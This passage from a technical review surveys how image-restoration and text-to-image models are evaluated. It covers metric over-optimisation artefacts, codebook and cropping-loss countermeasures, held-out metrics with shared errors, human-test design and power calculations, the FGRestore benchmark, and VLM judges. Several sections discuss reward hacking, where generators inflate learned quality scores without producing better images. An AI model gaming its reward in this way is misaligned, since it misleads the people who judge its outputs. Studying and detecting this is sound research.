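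No people rated the finished restorations. Most of the reduction in landmark error came from the fidelity terms, and fine-tuning with the full method raised MUSIQ by only 0.36 points.

### Restricting outputs to a codebook

Another approach limits the images that the network can produce. IQPIR, a method by Xiao and colleagues, does this with two codebooks, which are fixed lists of feature vectors learned from good photographs. Each has 1,024 entries. One codebook covers general structure, and the other is learned only from photographs whose quality score passes a threshold. IQPIR divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid and chooses one entry from each codebook for every cell. A decoder turns the chosen entries into a picture. Xiao and colleagues argue that a finite set of possible outputs contains far fewer images that score highly without looking good.

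A finite set of combinations cannot offer much protection by itself, because choosing two entries for each of the 256 cells still allows $2^{5120}$ of them. The decoder may matter more. It learned to rebuild good photographs and stays fixed while the rest of the network trains on the score. A fixed decoder similarly limited the damage when Fingscheidt and colleagues tuned codec encoders on VMAF NEG.

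Optimising without the codebook gave an average score of 0.93, against 0.87 with it, but the researchers found the codebook images more realistic and show examples to support this. On a version of MUSIQ that was not part of the reward, adding the score to the codebook model's loss raised the result from 76.04 to 76.86. Conditioning the network on quality scores, much as IQA-Adapter does, had earlier raised it more, from 73.53 to 75.95.

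Twelve people rated IQPIR's restored faces 4.03 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.72 for the next-best method. The complete method produced these faces, so the ratings do not show how much the codebook contributed.

### Comparing scores before and after cropping

*QualiTeacher* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a restoration network on real images degraded by rain, snow, haze and poor light, which have no clean originals to constrain the output. The network's training targets are restorations made by a slowly updated copy of itself. The network also receives a score for each target, and an extra loss pushes its best outputs towards higher scores. The scores combine MUSIQ, CLIP-IQA and BRISQUE, an older no-reference metric.

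When the researchers added this extra loss to a snow-removal model, all six held-out metrics rose, but grid-like patterns sometimes appeared in the background. They responded with a check on cropped images. The program restores the whole image and scores a random quarter of the result. It also crops the degraded image first, restores the crop and scores that. The loss is the difference between the two scores:

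$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{crop}}=\Big|\,Q\big(\mathrm{crop}(f(y))\big)-Q\big(f(\mathrm{crop}(y))\big)\Big|$$

The idea is that artefacts which inflate the score tend to change when the network processes a different area, so the loss targets patterns that depend on the surrounding image. If the network adds the same grid to every image and crop, both scores rise equally and the loss stays at zero.

In the published example, the grid disappeared when the cropping loss was added, and the held-out metrics rose slightly. Fifteen people rated the complete method at 3.58 out of 5 for snow removal, against 3.42 for the best rival, but they did not rate a version without the cropping loss.

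The finished model still produced grids in a few images. In the published examples, the grids disappeared when the researchers replaced MUSIQ with TOPIQ, which suggests that MUSIQ caused them. Xiao and colleagues suspect that MUSIQ scores repeated patterns highly because its training photographs included many sharp, regular textures. The unrestricted super-resolution experiment also used MUSIQ and produced stripes and grids, which fits that explanation.

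The MUSIQ version scored at least as well as the TOPIQ version on all eight evaluation metrics, including TOPIQ itself, so these scores would not have led the researchers to switch to TOPIQ. The grids affected only a few images, so they would have barely changed the averages even if the metrics had penalised them.

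## Testing whether a higher score means a better image

Whether a held-out metric detects damage to the images depends on which errors it shares with the score used for training. Held-out metrics showed the damage when Liu and colleagues used CLIP-IQA as a reward, but PickScore and ImageReward did not when Shen and colleagues trained FLUX on HPSv2.1.

### What a held-out metric can show

Put the trained score $S$, the held-out metric $H$ and human-rated quality $Q$ on one scale. Write $c$ for the error that the two metrics have in common, and $u$ and $v$ for the errors peculiar to each:

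$$S = Q + c + u,\qquad H = Q + c + v$$

Training on $S$ can raise $Q$, $c$ or $u$, but there is no particular reason for it to raise $v$. Suppose it adds 1.0 to $u$ and 0.5 to $c$ while quality falls by 0.3. Then $S$ rises by 1.2 and $H$ by 0.2. The small rise in $H$ shows that most of the gain was specific to $S$, but both scores rose while the images got worse. A metric without the common error $c$ would have fallen by 0.3.

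Metrics can make the same errors because they all reward sharpness, use the same network features (LPIPS and DISTS both use VGG), or were trained on the same data. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026) list the training data for several no-reference metrics in *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered*, a revised version of the position paper by Hu and colleagues. MUSIQ and Q-Align share three collections of rated photographs. Zhang and colleagues used Q-Align as the held-out check on training against MUSIQ, so that check was less independent than it looks.

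*GDRO* (2026) gives an example of shared bias. The researchers checked models trained with Flow-GRPO for reward hacking using UnifiedReward, a learned score that grades prompt match, coherence and style separately. On the GenEval task, the prompt-match grade rose along with the hacking, so they averaged only the other two grades. This correction is sensible, but it required knowing which grade was unreliable.

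A flat score on a held-out metric is harder to interpret. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning the image generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with different rewards. Metrics of the same family as the reward mostly improved, while PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent rise. The paper calls this reward hacking. The flat scores show that the gains were narrow, but the images may have stayed about as good as before. Even a falling score does not prove that the images got worse, since PSNR falls when a GAN adds realistic texture.

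### Designing a human test

Ding and colleagues' comparison of 44 networks is a good model for a human test. Raters had to choose between two results at a time and did not know the purpose of the test. The researchers randomised which result appeared on the left, so a habit of clicking on one side could not favour either network. Raters could take breaks during sessions of 500 comparisons.

The test also included five control pairs in which one image was plainly better, such as an original beside a noisy copy. The researchers planned to exclude anyone who got more than one of these wrong, and everyone passed. Five pairs is rather few, though, because someone clicking at random would pass with probability 6/32, or about 19%. With ten control pairs and the same limit of one mistake, the probability would be about 1%.

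The question put to raters matters as much as the procedure, since ESRGAN beat RankSRGAN on likeness to the original but lost to it on naturalness. A study should therefore report the wording of its question, and can include more than one. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators chose the image with the more accurate text and, separately, the one with better visual quality. A model trained to produce legible text could win the first comparison and lose the second. But only one person judged each comparison, so the results can't show how much annotators agreed.

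*VHA* (2026) examines invented detail in super-resolution. Two hundred people compared 540 restored images from six methods with the originals, giving each restored image about 20 ratings.

### How many judgements a test needs

Suppose people prefer method A to method B with probability $p$. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a study needs about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

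independent judgements. That is about 200 for a 60% preference and 780 for a 55% preference. For 52.3%, the preference between ESRGAN and RankSRGAN in PIPAL, it is about 3,700. Ding and colleagues' design gives roughly 100 direct judgements for any two networks on one task, enough to detect a preference of about 64%. Their Bradley-Terry scores also draw on each network's results against the other nine.

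Real judgements are rarely independent, because some images suit one method and some people have consistent tastes. If each image gets $m$ judgements and the correlation between judgements of the same image is $r$, then $N$ judgements are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. With $r=0.1$, a test on 20 images can never be worth more than 200 independent judgements, however many people take part. Fifty images with six judgements each reach the same level with only 300. Once a test has a few judgements per image, adding images usually helps more than adding raters.

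Repeated judgements by one person also provide less information than the same number of independent judgements. When Zhang and colleagues tested training against MUSIQ, 12 volunteers judged 25 pairs each. If those 300 judgements had been independent, the 95% interval around the 69.7% preference would have been about 64% to 75%. The published interval is 60% to 79%, roughly what 100 independent judgements would give.

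### Close pairs in FGRestore

Researchers often need to compare two restored images of nearly equal quality, such as the outputs of a method and its slightly improved successor. *Fine-Grained Image Quality Assessment for Perceptual Image Restoration* (Sheng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents FGRestore, a collection of such pairs.

They started from existing collections of rated images and formed 1,275,297 pairs, each with two restorations of the same picture. First they removed pairs whose ratings differed by more than a threshold, which experts set for each collection. Then they removed pairs with no visible difference, meaning those whose SSIM was above a cut-off. They set the cut-off by adding barely noticeable noise to 20,000 images and taking the median SSIM between the images and their noisy copies. The two filters left 30,886 pairs, or 2.4%.

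New raters judged only some of these pairs. Two teams of five trained annotators chose the better image or called the pair equal, and experts settled disagreements. Where a source collection already had ratings from pairwise choices, Sheng and colleagues took the answer from those ratings. Going by their list of sources, this seems to include all the deblurring and super-resolution pairs. Close ratings are uncertain, and in PIPAL even an image whose true rating is 20 points higher is preferred only 53% of the time. Some of the answers taken from ratings may therefore be wrong, in which case a perfect metric would score below 100%.

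For each metric, the table shows the SRCC between its scores and the ratings across all the images for a task, then the percentage of close pairs it ranked correctly. Sheng and colleagues first retrained most of the learned metrics on part of FGRestore. FGResQ is their own metric.

| Metric | Deblurring, SRCC | Deblurring, close pairs | Super-resolution, SRCC | Super-resolution, close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
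| PSNR | 0.19 | 63% | 0.30 | 62% |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 76% | 0.45 | 67% |
| DISTS | 0.91 | 85% | 0.48 | 66% |
| HyperIQA | 0.87 | 40% | 0.44 | 54% |
| DeQA-Score | 0.82 | 82% | 0.56 | 72% |
| FGResQ | 0.93 | 87% | 0.52 | 72% |

A metric with a high overall correlation could still rank close pairs poorly. On deblurred images, HyperIQA had an SRCC of 0.87 but ranked close pairs less accurately than guessing would. These results are so inconsistent that they may reflect a fault in the retraining or scoring. However, DeQA-Score had a similar problem on images with rain removed, where its SRCC of 0.51 was the highest of any metric but it ranked only 43% of close pairs correctly. In super-resolution, even the best metrics misranked more than a quarter of close pairs.

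Sheng and colleagues also divided the PIPAL images into five bands by human rating. LPIPS had an SRCC of 0.61 over the whole collection but averaged only 0.16 within the bands. They take such drops as evidence that metrics are inadequate for fine comparisons. They are right in practice, but the drop does not show that LPIPS is unusually bad at such comparisons. Images within a band differ less in quality, so errors of the same size lower the correlation more. If ratings are spread evenly and a metric's errors are equally large everywhere, an overall correlation of 0.61 implies only about 0.15 within one fifth of the range.

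DeQA-Score performed much better, with 0.75 overall and an average of 0.55 within the bands. But Yu and colleagues list PIPAL among its training data.

### What restoration papers report

User studies remain uncommon in restoration research. Of the methods in Yu and colleagues' table, 19.2% reported a user study, while 96.2% reported PSNR. The researchers chose these methods as representative, so the percentages describe their list rather than the whole field. They note that user studies became more frequent after 2024. They also note that Real-ESRGAN's code became very popular even though its developers put NIQE in an appendix and did not base their claims on scores.

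Yu and colleagues compared SUPIR with HAT and conclude that people preferred SUPIR overall but HAT for hand-drawn pictures and cartoons. One overall result may therefore not be enough, even when people do the judging.

That is probably right, but their figures show how often one model did "at least as well" as the other, which includes ties. For the hand-drawn pictures, HAT did at least as well in 77.7% of comparisons, so SUPIR won 22.3%, but HAT could have won anywhere from 0% to 77.7%. They also don't report the number of raters. Separate figures for wins, ties and losses would show which model won more often.

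The overall win rate also depends on the mix of pictures. Suppose a model wins 90% of comparisons on photographs and 30% on drawings. It wins 84% of comparisons on a test set that is one-tenth drawings, and 42% on one that is four-fifths drawings. Developers should therefore report each kind of picture separately, although each kind then needs enough judgements of its own.

### Should people or metrics decide?

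Yu and colleagues want human judgement to guide the evaluation of images made for people to look at, with metrics as tools. They acknowledge the main objections to this. Human tests are slow, expensive and hard to standardise. Preferences vary between people and cultures, and a person's own preferences may change over time. Metrics give the same result every time and let researchers compare methods across papers and years. In medicine, remote sensing and science, accuracy matters more than appeal.

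They largely accept these points. They reply that metrics now dominate in areas where they no longer fit, and that making human evaluation scalable and reproducible should be a research problem in its own right. This is a reasonable research programme, but it does not show that the problem can be solved.

The time needed for human judgements is a weaker objection for final results than for everyday development. At ten seconds each, 300 judgements take 50 minutes, which is reasonable for a paper whose main claim is that one method's images look better than another's. Comparing ten methods in all 45 pairings, with 300 judgements per pairing, takes 37.5 hours. Doing this for every saved version of a model would be impractical, so metrics will still be needed during development.

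Large public voting sites divide the work of judging images among many people. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 models, after filtering out careless voters and poor prompts. But the researchers used the votes to train a preference score, which brings back the risk of over-optimisation. They added a separate penalty for the reward hacking they had observed.

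Random disagreement averages out with enough judgements, and there is evidence that the resulting rankings can be repeated. For *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson had more than 40 AI researchers rate pairs of images from 14 generators. The generators' Elo ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with those from a much larger public voting site. College students also rated a subset, and the correlations between the two groups ranged from 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the quality rated. This does not rule out cultural differences, but it makes it hard to argue that human ratings are generally irreproducible. Averaging cannot remove real differences in taste. A 50% result could mean that nobody sees a difference or that two groups want opposite things, so a study should publish its individual votes.

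The objection about medical and scientific images is the strongest, and Yu and colleagues agree that these fields need separate criteria. Those criteria should test whether the relevant details are correct, in addition to measuring average error, as PSNR does. If a restoration adds a false spot of 10 by 10 pixels, 100 brightness levels off, to an otherwise perfect 512-by-512 image, the PSNR is still 42 dB, but a doctor could mistake the spot for disease.

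### Language models as judges

A vision-language model (VLM) is cheaper than a panel of people and can answer a specific question about an image. *Lost in Read-out* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested five open VLMs by asking about an image's quality and comparing the probabilities the model gave to the words "good" and "poor". The Spearman rank correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.81 over four image collections. Four of the models had correlations of 0.62 to 0.75 on AI-generated images, but only 0.11 to 0.18 on computer graphics.

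Compared with people, all five VLMs gave too much weight to colourfulness and too little to sharpness. MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA have the opposite problem with sharpness, since plain sharpening raises their scores, so a VLM might be a useful check on them. The bias towards colourfulness is a problem for text-to-image models, because training on preference scores can make colours too strong and a VLM might give the resulting images high scores.

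The models' internal values contained more information about quality than their answers did. On one collection of photographs, a linear formula fitted to the vision network's internal values reached an SRCC of at least 0.90. Li and colleagues then used 2,000 human ratings to rewrite a single neuron near the output, which raised the smallest model's SRCC from 0.64 to 0.80. They had to refit the correction for AI-generated images. People therefore need to rate at least a sample of the kind of image being tested before a VLM can score the rest.

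A model's overall ratings can also agree with people's for different reasons. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated with people's at 0.46, close to PickScore's 0.50. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings depended strongly on whether the requested objects were present, while people's depended on this only a little. Models also had trouble recognising distorted human bodies, which people found easy. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

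*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that VLMs judging image captions tend to prefer their own, and that a panel of several models shows less of this bias. This may not hold for images, but Bhatnagar's VLM judges wrongly passed more images when another VLM had selected them.

In restoration, a VLM can check for altered content, which no-reference metrics don't measure. *HarnessIR* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used general image editors to restore damaged photographs. Used directly, the editors sometimes rewrote text and in one case turned night into day. On 200 photographs without originals, GPT-Image-2.5 had the highest MUSIQ score of the 12 systems tested (72.9), but a VLM judge gave it only 16.9 out of 100 for preserving content.

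The judge compares each result with the damaged input and gives one score for removing damage, $D$, and another for preserving content, $F$. The combined score is $\sqrt{DF}$, so a program cannot do well by leaving the photograph almost unchanged. PromptIR, an older restoration network, got 90.4 for preservation but only 11.2 for removing damage, and its average combined score was 21.0.

Kong and colleagues' system, HarnessIR, uses VLMs to write the editor's instructions and to decide whether to try again. With the editor Nano Banana 2, it raised the combined score from 47.3 to 62.9 on these photographs. A VLM had helped choose the edited images, so a VLM judge may have overlooked some of their faults. But on a second set of 200 photographs that did have originals, the system also raised PSNR by 2.7 dB and improved LPIPS from 0.309 to 0.246. Neither metric uses a language model, so these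 gains are better evidence than the judge's score alone that the system preserved more of the original.
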